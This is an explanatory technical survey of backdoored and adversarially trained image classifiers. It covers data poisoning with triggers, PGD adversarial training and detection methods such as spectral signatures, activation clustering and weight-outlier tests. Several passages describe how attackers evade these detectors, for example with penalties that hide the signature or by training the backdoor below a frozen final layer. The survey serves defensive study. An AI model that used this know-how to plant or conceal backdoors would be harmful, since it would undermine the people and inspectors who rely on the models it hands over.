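# Internal signatures of backdoored and adversarially trained neural networks

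## Backdoors, adversarial training and what an inspector compares

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training sets the weights by correcting the network's errors on examples, and ordinary training aims only for accuracy. A backdoor, sometimes called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into the network. The network is meant to work normally until a secret pattern, the trigger, appears in its input, and then give an answer the attacker chose. Adversarial training is a defence against small hostile changes to the input, and trains the network to keep its answer despite them.

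An internal signature is a measurable pattern in a network's weights, activations or gradients that is associated with a particular kind of training. Inspectors look for signatures of backdoors because a backdoored network behaves well on ordinary inputs. Adversarial training is legitimate but also changes a network's internals, so an inspector who finds an unusual pattern still has to work out which kind of training produced it.

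### Adversarial examples and triggers

An image classifier passes pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds constants called biases and applies a simple nonlinear function. The results are the layer's activations. In *BadNets*, the first paper on backdoors in image classifiers, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) write a layer's computation as aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where aᵢ stands for the activations of layer i. The last layer turns its activations into a probability for each class, and the most probable class is the network's answer. An inspector can read the weights from the file because they stay the same once training ends, but must run the network to see the activations, which depend on the input. A gradient measures how much the network's error would change if a weight or a pixel changed slightly.

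An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The attacker leaves the training alone and looks for a change to the input that fools the trained network. Researchers limit the size of this change with a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) lists the usual ways of measuring the change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values changed. With an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may alter every pixel by up to ε.

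An attacker plants a backdoor during training, usually by poisoning the training set. The attacker stamps a trigger on some training images and labels them with a target class, the output the trigger is meant to force. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. In Chen and Liu's notation, a network with a successful backdoor gives the true label y for a test image x and the target class t for x + Δ, the same image with the trigger Δ added. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the target class.

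Gu and colleagues showed how well this can work with a detector for American road signs. Their trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the target label was "speed-limit sign". The backdoored network classified about 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They then stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Checking accuracy on held-out images would not have exposed the backdoor, because none of those images contains the trigger.

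An attacker doesn't need to run the training either. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) considers a user who trains the network on data from an outside source. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, as few as 250 mislabelled images were enough to plant a backdoor, a poisoning rate of about 0.5%. The resulting networks classified close to 90% of test images containing the trigger as the target class, and matched the 92–93% accuracy of a network trained on clean data.

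*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US standards agency's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists evasion (the use of adversarial examples) and backdoor poisoning as separate violations of integrity because adversarial examples and triggers enter at different stages. The two can look much alike from the outside. If a small patch on an image makes a network fail badly, somebody may have planted that weakness, or a search may have found one that was already there.

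### The two training objectives

Let θ stand for all the weights, and let the loss L(θ, x, y) measure how far the network's answer on image x is from the label y. Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes the total loss on the training examples as small as possible. Poisoning keeps that objective and changes the data:

> **Poisoned training:** minimise over θ: Σ L(θ, x, y) over the clean examples + Σ L(θ, x + Δ, t) over the poisoned ones

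Adversarial training keeps the data and changes the objective:

> **Adversarial training:** minimise over θ: E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here E is the average over images and their labels, and δ is the hostile change. Poisoned training gives the altered image the attacker's label t, so the network learns to respond to the alteration. Adversarial training keeps the true label y, so the network learns to ignore the alteration.

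Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the defence this min-max form and a practical way to carry it out. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network. No exact solution is available for a deep network, so they approximate it by projected gradient descent, or PGD, which goes as follows for each image:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
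2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Wherever a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights to lower the loss on the altered image.

One step is xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL)), where Π is the projection. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Seven such steps could move a pixel by 14 units, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8.

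PGD might miss the worst change. To see how much this matters, the same researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images. The restarts ended in many different places but at very similar loss values, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. The test does not rule out a rare, much worse change that such attacks fail to find.

Adversarially trained networks lose some accuracy on unaltered images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared networks on CIFAR-10 with the same budget of 8. The network trained in the ordinary way scored 92.2% on unaltered images and 0% under attack, while the adversarially trained network scored 79.6% and 41.9%.

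A robust network should also resist triggers that fit within the budget, but many triggers do not fit. A one-pixel trigger is tiny by the ℓ0 measure, but it may change that pixel across much of its range. Tran and colleagues point out that only a very large ε would cover such a trigger. Adversarial training with a normal budget never exposes the network to a change of that size.

### Four cases and a buyer with one file

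A network can therefore be backdoored, adversarially trained, both or neither. Below, a clean network is one without an implanted trigger, whether or not it is robust.

| Network | Ordinary images | Small hostile changes | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard clean | Accurate | Easily fooled | Accurate |
| Standard backdoored | Accurate | Easily fooled | Gives the target class |
| Robust clean | Somewhat less accurate | Often resists | Accurate |
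| Robust backdoored | Somewhat less accurate | Often resists | Gives the target class |

The recipient of a finished network can measure its accuracy on labelled images and test its resistance to small changes by running PGD. These tests distinguish standard networks from robust ones, but they can't fill in the last column of the table because only the attacker knows the trigger. A robust backdoored network is a particular problem because it would pass the robustness check, which might reassure a careful buyer.

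Many organisations are in the buyer's position, taking models from vendors and open repositories or building on somebody else's pre-trained model, often with little or no view of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors, gives this as the reason the programme concentrated on finished models. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan on 26 November 2026 that covered 3,273,389 public repositories on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. The scan found five malicious models, but the malicious material was in spare bytes at the end of the file and in the template that formats a user's prompt. A tool can remove such material without changing the weights, so it would not remove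 a backdoor in the weights.

Retraining a backdoored network for a new task does not always remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took their backdoored American sign network and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network's accuracy on Swedish signs fell from 74.9% without the old trigger to 61.6% with it. The same trigger lowered the accuracy of a counterpart with no backdoor by only 2.5 points.

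False alarms also do harm. A buyer who mistakes robustness training for sabotage discards a network that somebody paid extra to harden. Reese and colleagues warn that trying to remove a backdoor always reduces accuracy, so repairing a clean network as a precaution makes it less accurate with no benefit.

### One linear classifier, four ways

A small worked example shows how the two treatments can interfere with each other. It adapts a model by Tsipras and colleagues in which one feature (a property of the input) predicts the label well and many others predict it weakly.

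As an example, suppose a classifier has twelve inputs and must choose between class +1 and class −1. One strong input has size 1 and always has the same sign as the correct class. Ten weak inputs also have that sign, but each has size 0.1. The twelfth is the trigger input, which is normally 0 and which the attacker sets to 1 to get class +1. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total. The score margin is that total multiplied by the correct label, so a positive margin means a correct answer.

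Now allow a hostile change of up to ε = 0.2 in every input. The attacker's best move is to push each input by the full 0.2 in whichever direction hurts, and each push costs the classifier 0.2 times the absolute size of the weight on that input. So:

> worst-case margin = score margin − ε × (sum of absolute weights)

For a linear classifier this is exact, and no search is necessary.

The standard classifier puts a weight of 1 on the strong input and on each weak input, and 0 on the trigger. Its margin is 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2, so it classifies every clean example correctly. Its absolute weights add up to 11, so an attacker can always fool it by lowering the margin to 2 − 0.2 × 11 = −0.2.

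A weight of 3 on the trigger input adds a backdoor. Nothing changes on clean examples, where that input is 0. When the trigger appears on an example of class −1, the total goes from −2 to +1 and the classifier gives the target class. Any trigger weight above 2 would work.

Adversarial training, by contrast, removes the weight on the weak inputs, because each unit of that weight adds 0.1 to the margin but the worst-case perturbation subtracts 0.2. The classifier keeps a weight of 1 on the strong input, which gives a margin of 1 and a worst-case margin of 0.8. Tsipras and colleagues prove a corresponding result for their own model, in which adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight when ε is at least twice their average size.

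The same does not happen to the trigger input if the training data are poisoned. The trigger moves this input by 1, five times the budget, so each unit of weight on it adds 1 to the margin for the target class on triggered examples, while changes within the budget can subtract only 0.2. Suppose the strong weight is 1 and the trigger weight is v. The worst-case margin is then 0.8 − 0.2v on clean examples and 0.8v − 1.2 on triggered examples of class −1, counting the target class as correct. Both margins equal 0.4 at v = 2. With that weight, no change within the budget can make the classifier misclassify a clean example or stop the backdoor from working. Experiments are needed to determine whether deep networks behave the same way.

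| Classifier | Weights: strong / each weak / trigger | Clean margin | Worst-case clean margin | Total for a triggered class −1 example | Largest weight's share of total absolute weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard clean | 1 / 1 / 0 | 2 | −0.2 | −2 | 9% |
| Standard backdoored | 1 / 1 / 3 | 2 | −0.8 | +1 | 21% |
| Robust clean | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 | 0.8 | −1 | 100% |
| Robust backdoored | 1 / 0 / 2 | 1 | 0.4 | +1 | 67% |

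An inspector who assumes that a backdoor needs a few unusually heavy weights might measure the share of total absolute weight that the largest one holds. Among the standard classifiers, this test correctly ranks the backdoored one (21%) above the clean one (9%). But the robust clean classifier has the highest share of all four, at 100%. The robust backdoored classifier has a lower share, 67%, because the backdoor adds a second heavy weight.

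The inspector's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the reference models, the networks of known origin that detectors commonly use to establish a normal score. If all the references here are standard clean classifiers, 100% looks like obvious tampering, but if they are robust clean classifiers, 100% is expected and 67% is unusual.

The example illustrates the problem but isn't evidence about deep networks. Its weights are hand-picked, and its trigger has its own input, so that input's weight alone (0, 3, 0 and 2 in the four cases) shows whether there is a backdoor. A deep network can spread its response to a trigger over many weights in many layers. Adversarial training does remove weight from weakly correlated inputs on real data, at least in linear classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues trained such classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, and the robust one put no weight on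 pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by ε.

### Scoring a detector

Research on backdoor detectors often reports the false-positive rate, the share of clean models that a detector wrongly flags as backdoored. This rate depends on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a model. In the linear example, a threshold of 15% catches both backdoored classifiers but also flags one of the two clean ones, a false-positive rate of 50%. At a threshold of 80%, the detector misses both backdoored classifiers and still flags the robust clean one.

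The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so it needs no threshold. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For the largest-weight test, the AUC is 1 among the standard classifiers and 0 among the robust ones. Over all four classifiers it is 0.5, because the backdoored classifier scores higher in two of the four possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean classifier. A detector's AUC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kinds of clean network were in the test.

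The US programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. According to Reese and colleagues, the competing teams spent a good deal of effort adjusting their stated probabilities, for instance by clipping them away from 0 and 1. The programme later switched to AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models. Detectors could also confuse backdoors with ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples, so the evaluators built the test models to be as resistant to those examples as was reasonable. False positives remained a major problem, and many turned out to be plain misclassification errors.

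Even a detector with a low false-positive rate can produce many false alarms when clean models vastly outnumber backdoored ones. If a detector with a 1% false-positive rate could run on every repository in the scan Düzgün describes, and nearly all of them were clean, it would wrongly flag about 33,000.

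## How a backdoor changes a network's activations

In a deep image classifier, the trigger is a small change to the pixels rather than a separate input as in the linear example, and the network's response to it builds up over many layers. Someone who can run the network on the same images with and without the trigger can trace this response by comparing the activations.

### From the trigger to the target class

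The early layers of an image classifier respond mostly to simple patterns such as edges, and the later layers combine these into evidence for particular classes. A trigger first changes the early activations. Training on poisoned data adjusts the later layers to turn this change into strong evidence for the target class. An image without the trigger doesn't produce this change, so the network processes it almost as a clean network would.

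In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023) compared genuine images of the target class with triggered images that the network had assigned to that class. At each layer, they averaged the activations of some genuine images to get a centroid, then measured the cosine similarity between each image's activations and that centroid. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

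The gap between the two groups widened as the images moved through the network. In the second half, the activations of the genuine images began to align with the centroid, while those of the triggered images still pointed in other directions. The triggered images' activations then turned towards the target class within a few layers. Jebreel and colleagues call the layer with the widest gap the critical layer. The gap can almost disappear by the end of the network, since the network is about to assign both groups to the same class.

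The last step is simple enough to write down. The final layer has one row of weights, w_c, for each class c, and multiplies the activations it receives by that row to get the class's score. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, estimated the direction d in which a trigger moves those activations. They took the average activations of triggered images, subtracted the average for the same images without the trigger, and scaled the result to length 1. Moving an image's activations a distance s along d changes each score like this:

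> new score for class c = old score + s × (w_c · d)

In their backdoored networks, w_c · d was large and positive for the target class and small for the others. A shift along d therefore favours the target class whatever the image shows. To check this, Abad and colleagues shifted the activations of 100 CIFAR-10 images without triggers along d. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the distance that the trigger would have moved the activations, and to nearly 100% at the full distance.

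### Why triggered images form a separate group

Suppose an attacker stamps a trigger on photographs of aeroplanes and labels them "bird". A network trained on these images alongside real birds learns to give both the same label for different reasons. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argue in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that this difference should be visible in the activations. The network still has to tell ordinary aeroplanes from birds, but it does not have to separate kinds of bird nearly as much. A stamped aeroplane still looks mostly like an aeroplane, so its activations should stay fairly close to those of other aeroplanes. When Chen and colleagues plotted the activations of a backdoored digit classifier, the triggered digits lay near clean digits of their original class.

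Tran and colleagues give the trigger itself a larger role in their explanation. The trigger predicts the attacker's label very well, so training amplifies the activations that respond to it. Pixels alone don't separate the clean images from the poisoned ones, because photographs of birds differ from one another far more than a small mark changes any of them. The detection test failed when Tran and colleagues ran it directly on the pixels.

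### Spectral signatures

Their test, called spectral signatures, looks for the direction in which the activations of a class vary most. It works as follows:

1. Train the network on the suspect data. For one class, run every training image with that label through the network and record its activations R(xᵢ) at a late layer.
2. Subtract the class average R̄ from each set of activations.
3. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and compute its top right singular vector v. This is the direction of length 1 along which the rows vary most.
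4. Score each image by its squared projection onto that direction: τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the defender expects.
6. Repeat for every class, then retrain the network from scratch on the remaining images.

To see why v should point towards the poisoned images, let p be the poisoned fraction of the class. Let μ_D and μ_W be the average activations of the clean and poisoned images, and let Δ be the difference between the two averages. The covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in every direction, is then

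> Σ = (1 − p)Σ_D + pΣ_W + p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ

The first two terms are the variation within each group. The last term comes from the distance between the groups and adds variance only along Δ. If that distance is large enough, the last term outweighs the others and v lies close to Δ.

Suppose that 5% of a class is poisoned, that the clean and poisoned images each have a variance of 1 in every direction, and that their averages are 11 units apart. The variance along Δ is then 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 121, or about 6.7, compared with 1 in every direction perpendicular to Δ. The class average is 0.55 units from the clean average and 10.45 from the poisoned average, so clean images have an average score of about 1.3 and poisoned images about 110.

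Tran and colleagues prove a general condition. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, the test can separate them whenever

> ‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/p

Under this condition, v captures at least two thirds of the squared distance between the averages, so the averages are at least 2σ/√p apart along v. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often values fall far from their average, at most a fraction p of either group lies more than σ/√p from its own average. A cut-off halfway between the averages therefore puts nearly all of each group on the correct side.

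The required distance grows as the poisoned share of the class shrinks, from about 11σ at 5% to about 24σ at 1%. Tran and colleagues call the exact constant somewhat arbitrary, and the test may still work at smaller distances.

Real activations behaved much as the argument predicts. A matrix's singular values measure its spread along successive directions. When Tran and colleagues added triggered cars to the cat class of CIFAR-10, the largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884. The second largest was then 1,031, close to the old maximum, which is consistent with the trigger adding a new main direction and the old one becoming second. Simpler statistics were worse at separating clean from triggered images. The lengths of the activation vectors, for example, overlapped heavily between the two groups.

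The main results cover 16 training runs with eight combinations of trigger, source class and target class, at poisoning levels of 5% and 10% of the target class. Removal left no poisoned images in nine of the runs. After retraining, the attack success rate was never more than 0.8 points above the rate for a network trained on clean data. At the 5% level the method discards 375 images from every class, including unpoisoned classes, but accuracy on clean images stayed between 92.2% and 93.0%.

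The test also worked on a more varied target class. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and poisoned it with images of cars that contained the trigger. The removal step eliminated every poisoned image in all eight runs.

Its worst result was for a single grey pixel on aeroplanes labelled as birds, where 57 of the 250 poisoned images were not removed. That backdoor was already weak, with a success rate of 74.2%, and those 57 images were too few to implant it again. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also lists the single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as a case in which triggered and clean images separate poorly.

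### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues' method, activation clustering, looks for two groups instead of one dominant direction. It also begins by training a network on the suspect data and recording activations, here from the last hidden layer. For each class, it uses independent component analysis to reduce each image's activations to about ten numbers. It then applies k-means clustering, which divides the images into two groups so that each image is close to the average of its own group.

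K-means produces two groups even when the class is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues tried three checks:

- **Retraining.** Train a new network without the suspect group, then classify the images in that group. If most of them get their given label, the group is probably clean. If most go to some other class, it is probably poisoned, and that class is where the images came from.
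- **Size.** Compare the two groups. A clean class tends to split fairly evenly, while a poisoned class splits into a large clean group and a small poisoned one.
- **Fit.** Compute the silhouette score, which measures how well two groups describe the data. A high score suggests poison.

When 10% of each class in a set of handwritten digits was poisoned, clustering the activations correctly sorted 99.97% of the images into clean and poisoned, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The retraining check was the most reliable of the three checks. It divides the number of images in a group that are classified as their given label by the number classified as the most common other class. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones.

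The checks that take less computation failed on a class of American warning signs with 30% poison. The class split 71/29, but two clean digit classes split 70/30. The warning-sign class had a silhouette score of 0.09 with or without the poison.

The spectral signatures test requires the defender to guess the amount of poison, and it removes images from every class without checking whether that class is poisoned. Activation clustering forms its groups without this guess, but the defender needs a further check to interpret them.

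### Choosing the layer

Activation clustering did much worse when Jebreel and colleagues tried it on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Against a small patch trigger, it caught only 0.3% of triggered images when it used the usual late layer. The trigger was visible in other layers, though, and the same method caught 96.3% when it used the ones the researchers had selected.

The best layer for separating triggered images from clean ones also depends on the attack. *FLARE* (2024), a study of ways to clean poisoned training sets, compared 2,000 clean and triggered images at several depths. Images with patch triggers separated from clean images in early and middle layers, though in one version of the attack the separation faded in later layers. Images altered by WaNet, which slightly warps the whole image, showed no clear separation in most layers.

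Jebreel and colleagues turned their measurements into a test for images arriving at a deployed network. It needs a small set of clean images but no training data. For each class, the test finds the layer where clean images' cosine similarity to the centroid rises most. It then adds up an image's similarities at that layer and the two before it. It flags a new image if this total is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the average for clean images of the class the network has chosen.

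Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, this method detected 98.1% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 1.3% of clean ones. On the traffic signs, it detected all the triggered images and wrongly flagged 5.9% of clean ones.

An attacker who controls training can try to evade such a test by penalising any difference in direction between triggered images and genuine ones. Jebreel and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with penalties of increasing strength. At one setting, the network kept 90.3% accuracy, and their test still detected 94.2% of triggered images, compared with 26.2% for activation clustering. A slightly stronger penalty cut their test's detection rate to 24.2%, but the network's accuracy fell to 80.0%, which a buyer would probably notice.

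### Backdoor directions in vision transformers

The networks described so far are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. A stack of blocks then processes the tokens and moves information between them. An extra token, the class token, collects information from the whole image, and the network bases its answer on that token.

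Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied ready-made backdoored transformers with 12 blocks. They borrowed a method from research on language models, where a single direction in the activations can control whether a model refuses a request. At each layer l they computed

> rˡ = average of (activations with the trigger − activations of the same image without it)

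They did this once for the class token alone and once for all the tokens together. If rˡ carries the backdoor, adding it to a clean image's activations should produce the target class, and subtracting it from a triggered image's activations should restore the true class. They also removed the direction from the weights by replacing each relevant weight matrix W with W − r̂r̂ᵀW, where r̂ is the direction at the most representative layer, scaled to length 1. After that edit, the output of those parts of the network has no component along r̂.

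The results below are averages over 33 models whose backdoors worked at least 90% of the time.

| Intervention | Images given the target class | Triggered images given their true class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% of triggered images | 2.1% |
| Add or subtract the class-token direction | 67.6% of clean images | 21.3% |
| Add or subtract the all-token direction | 93.7% of clean images | 53.8% |
| Remove the direction from the weights | 6.7% of triggered images | 64.7% |

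Removing the direction from the weights lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 82.8% to 82.0%. This is good evidence that the direction helps cause the backdoor behaviour. The network still misclassified many triggered images, partly because the trigger also distorts the picture.

The clear exception was the blended attack, which lays a faint fixed pattern over the whole image. On the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, removing the direction from one such model only reduced the attack success rate from 99.5% to 53.9%, so a single direction evidently does not capture all of that backdoor.

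The layer at which a direction becomes effective depends on the kind of trigger. A fixed patch or pattern always changes the same tokens in the same way, so the all-token direction is effective from the earliest layers. The class-token direction has little effect at first, then becomes effective over two or three layers as the network gathers information about the trigger into that token.

Subtle triggers that cover the whole image, such as WaNet's warp, reach the class token earlier than fixed patches. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can detect such a trigger in each token separately, but must recognise particular patterns in particular places to detect a patch. For one nearly invisible trigger, the class-token direction took effect at around the fifth or sixth layer in all three image sets they tested. But some subtle triggers change from image to image, and adding one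 fixed vector in the early layers does not fully reproduce their effect.

### Subtracting the direction at run time

Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, use such directions to repair a network's answers as it runs. In their example, a self-driving car encounters a road sign with a trigger on it. The car can't just reject the image, because it still needs to know what the sign means. Their method, FIRE (Feature-space Inference-time REpair), subtracts the estimated direction from the activations at one layer, then runs the rest of the network as usual.

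They first tested the idea with known triggers, estimating each direction from 100 pairs of clean and triggered images. They tried the subtraction at five points in convolutional networks, numbered here from 1 (earliest) to 5 (latest). The table gives accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images for four of the seven attacks.

| Trigger | No repair | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 | Accuracy on clean images |
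|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 5.3% | 91.1% | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.3% | 78.6% | 91.8% |
| Faint overlay | 0.2% | 93.0% | 90.2% | 78.8% | 67.6% | 50.6% | 93.6% |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 3.9% | 13.3% | 7.3% | 89.7% | 87.4% | 60.0% | 91.2% |
| Pattern that varies by image | 2.5% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 8.8% | 22.4% | 88.1% | 91.3% |

Each trigger has at least one point where the repair works well, but the repair can be almost useless at other points. In 13 of the 21 combinations of attack, image set and network, repairing at the best point brought accuracy on triggered images to within two percentage points of clean accuracy. The largest shortfall across all 21 was 13.4 points.

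For several attacks, the best place to repair an image is earlier than the critical layers that Jebreel and colleagues found best for detection. Ahlers and colleagues explain that the repair must come after the trigger has become a consistent shift but before the network has discarded the rest of the image. A detector doesn't need to preserve the image, so it can use a later layer, where clean and triggered images are furthest apart.

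In real use the defender does not know the trigger, so FIRE relies on a separate detector to flag suspicious images. It estimates the trigger's effect by averaging the activations of the flagged images and subtracting the average for about 100 clean ones. It combines this with a second estimate, made by comparing each flagged image with a blurred and recoloured copy. The second estimate assumes that blurring and recolouring damage the trigger more than the picture. FIRE then tries subtracting the combined estimate at each point in the network, starting with the earliest, and accepts the first repair that changes the network's answer.

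The estimate improves as more triggered images arrive. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller of two networks, average accuracy over the seven attacks was 21.8% on the first flagged image and 72.8% on the tenth. When a fifth of the flagged images were clean, accuracy on the tenth fell to 68.5%.

Ahlers and colleagues compared FIRE with ZIP, which uses a generative model to clean the image itself. FIRE did better in 9 of the 21 combinations on the first image and in all 21 by the tenth image. It took roughly 12 to 26 milliseconds per image, while ZIP took at least about 1.4 seconds. A much simpler method, which shrinks the image and pads its edges, took only 3 to 5 milliseconds and beat FIRE's tenth-image accuracy in two combinations.

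### What each test needs

| Test | What it needs | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | The poisoned training set, a limit on the expected poison and the means to retrain | Training images to remove |
| Activation clustering | The poisoned training set, plus retraining for the most reliable check | Suspect groups within each class |
| Layer-wise test (Jebreel and colleagues) | Clean images of each class and the incoming images | A decision on each incoming image |
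| Vision-transformer directions (Karayalçin and colleagues) | The trigger, or pairs of clean and triggered images | A direction to study or remove |
| FIRE | Triggered images flagged by another detector and about 100 clean images | Corrected answers |

The buyer of a finished model typically has only the network and perhaps some clean images. The buyer therefore can't use spectral signatures or activation clustering, which need the poisoned training set, or the vision-transformer method, which needs the trigger. The layer-wise test and FIRE can work on a finished model, but only once somebody has used the trigger against it. They may protect a network in service, but the buyer can't use them to decide whether to accept it.

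All these results also come from networks without adversarial training, and tests of this kind can fail on robust ones. To check for a backdoor before deploying a network, a buyer has to examine the weights or search for an input that triggers it.

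## How a backdoor changes a network's weights

Poisoned training can raise the average weight in the target class's row of the final layer, which makes that layer the easiest place to start examining the weights. An inspector can check that average without any images or knowledge of the trigger.

### Why the target class's weights grow

As before, w_c is the final layer's row of weights for class c. Let z stand for the activations that reach the layer, b_c for the class's bias and p_c for the probability that the network gives the class. With the bias included, the class's score is w_c · z + b_c. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class. Its gradient with respect to the row w_c is (p_c − y_c)z, where y_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Training moves the weights against the gradient,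 so one step changes the row like this:

> new w_c = old w_c + η(y_c − p_c)z

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In most image classifiers, z has passed through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with 0. No entry of z is negative, so the sign of (y_c − p_c) determines which way the whole row moves, and that sign is positive only for the labelled class.

A poisoned training image might show a stop sign with a trigger on it, labeled "speed limit". Early in training, the network might give "stop" a probability of 0.90 and "speed limit" a probability of 0.02. A gradient step on this image then adds 0.98ηz to the speed-limit row of the final layer's weights and subtracts 0.90ηz from the stop row, where η is the learning rate and z is the layer's input. Since z has no negative entries, every weight in the speed-limit row rises or stays the same.

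Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) argue in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* that the target class's row of weights should end up with a higher average than the other rows. An ordinary class's row gains weight only from images of that class. The target row also gains weight from triggered images of every other class, which still contain most of their original features.

The argument predicts the direction of the change in the target row's weights but not its size. Clean images of other classes lower these weights whenever the network gives them some probability of belonging to the target class, so the final weights depend on the balance between these decreases and the increases. The argument also assumes that the trigger has to work on images of every class.

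### Testing for an outlier

Fields and colleagues turned the prediction into a test that needs no images and almost no computing. It averages the weights in each row and finds how far the largest average stands apart from the rest:

> Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest)

This is the statistic from Dixon's Q test, a standard way to look for one outlier in a small sample. If the largest, second largest and smallest row averages of an eight-class network are 0.015, 0 and −0.010, then Q is 0.015 / 0.025 = 0.6. For eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence.

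They tried the test on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from seven families of network design. Some triggers were small coloured polygons, and others were Instagram filters that altered the whole image. With a threshold of 0.38, the test caught 98% of the polygon backdoors and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean networks. Filter backdoors were harder to detect, and the paper's table of error rates shows that the test caught about 84% of them at a false-positive rate of 9%. A sentence in the paper gives 98% instead, but a conference poster by Fields and colleagues gives 85%, which supports the table.

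Q also tended to be higher when the attacker had poisoned more of the training data, as expected from the gradient argument. The correlation was 0.27 for polygons and 0.51 for filters.

An attacker who adds poisoned images to the target class also makes that class larger, which might raise its weights even without a trigger. Fields and colleagues checked this on the German traffic signs, where class sizes vary widely. The target row stood out whether the target class had 210 training images or 2,250. The test perfectly separated 20 clean traffic-sign networks from 40 backdoored ones.

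The detection method missed a backdoor that an attacker had added to an already trained age classifier. The attack raised the average weight of the target row and lowered the averages of the other rows, but the target row's average had started unusually low, so it did not become an outlier. Comparing the weights with those of the original network would have revealed the change, but a buyer with only the backdoored file could not make that comparison.

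An attacker who knows about the test can also train the network to evade it. Fields and colleagues added a penalty on the gap between the target row's average and the overall average. The penalty hid the outlier but lowered clean accuracy from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. It also left a new trace by shifting many weights in the target row to the same small negative value. The poster also describes evading the test by freezing the final layer of a clean network and training the backdoor into the earlier layers. This hid the signature too, again with some loss of accuracy and attack success.

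### When the average weight does not rise

The test did worse in a much larger comparison. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, ran it on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks, covering 12 designs and a wide range of triggers. They tuned its threshold separately for each combination of network design and image set, but it still detected only 64% of the backdoored networks and flagged 11% of the clean ones.

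To see why, suppose a trigger changes the final activations from z to z + δ. The target class t beats another class j if

> (w_t − w_j) · z + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) > 0

On an image of class j, the first term is normally negative, and the other two have to outweigh it. Training can achieve this by making the target row larger overall, by adjusting only the weights that line up with δ, or by raising the bias b_t. Only the first reliably raises the row's average. In one network with a blended trigger, the target row's average looked ordinary, but its bias was the largest of all the classes. In other networks, the change that revealed the backdoor was a longer tail in the distribution of the target row's weights.

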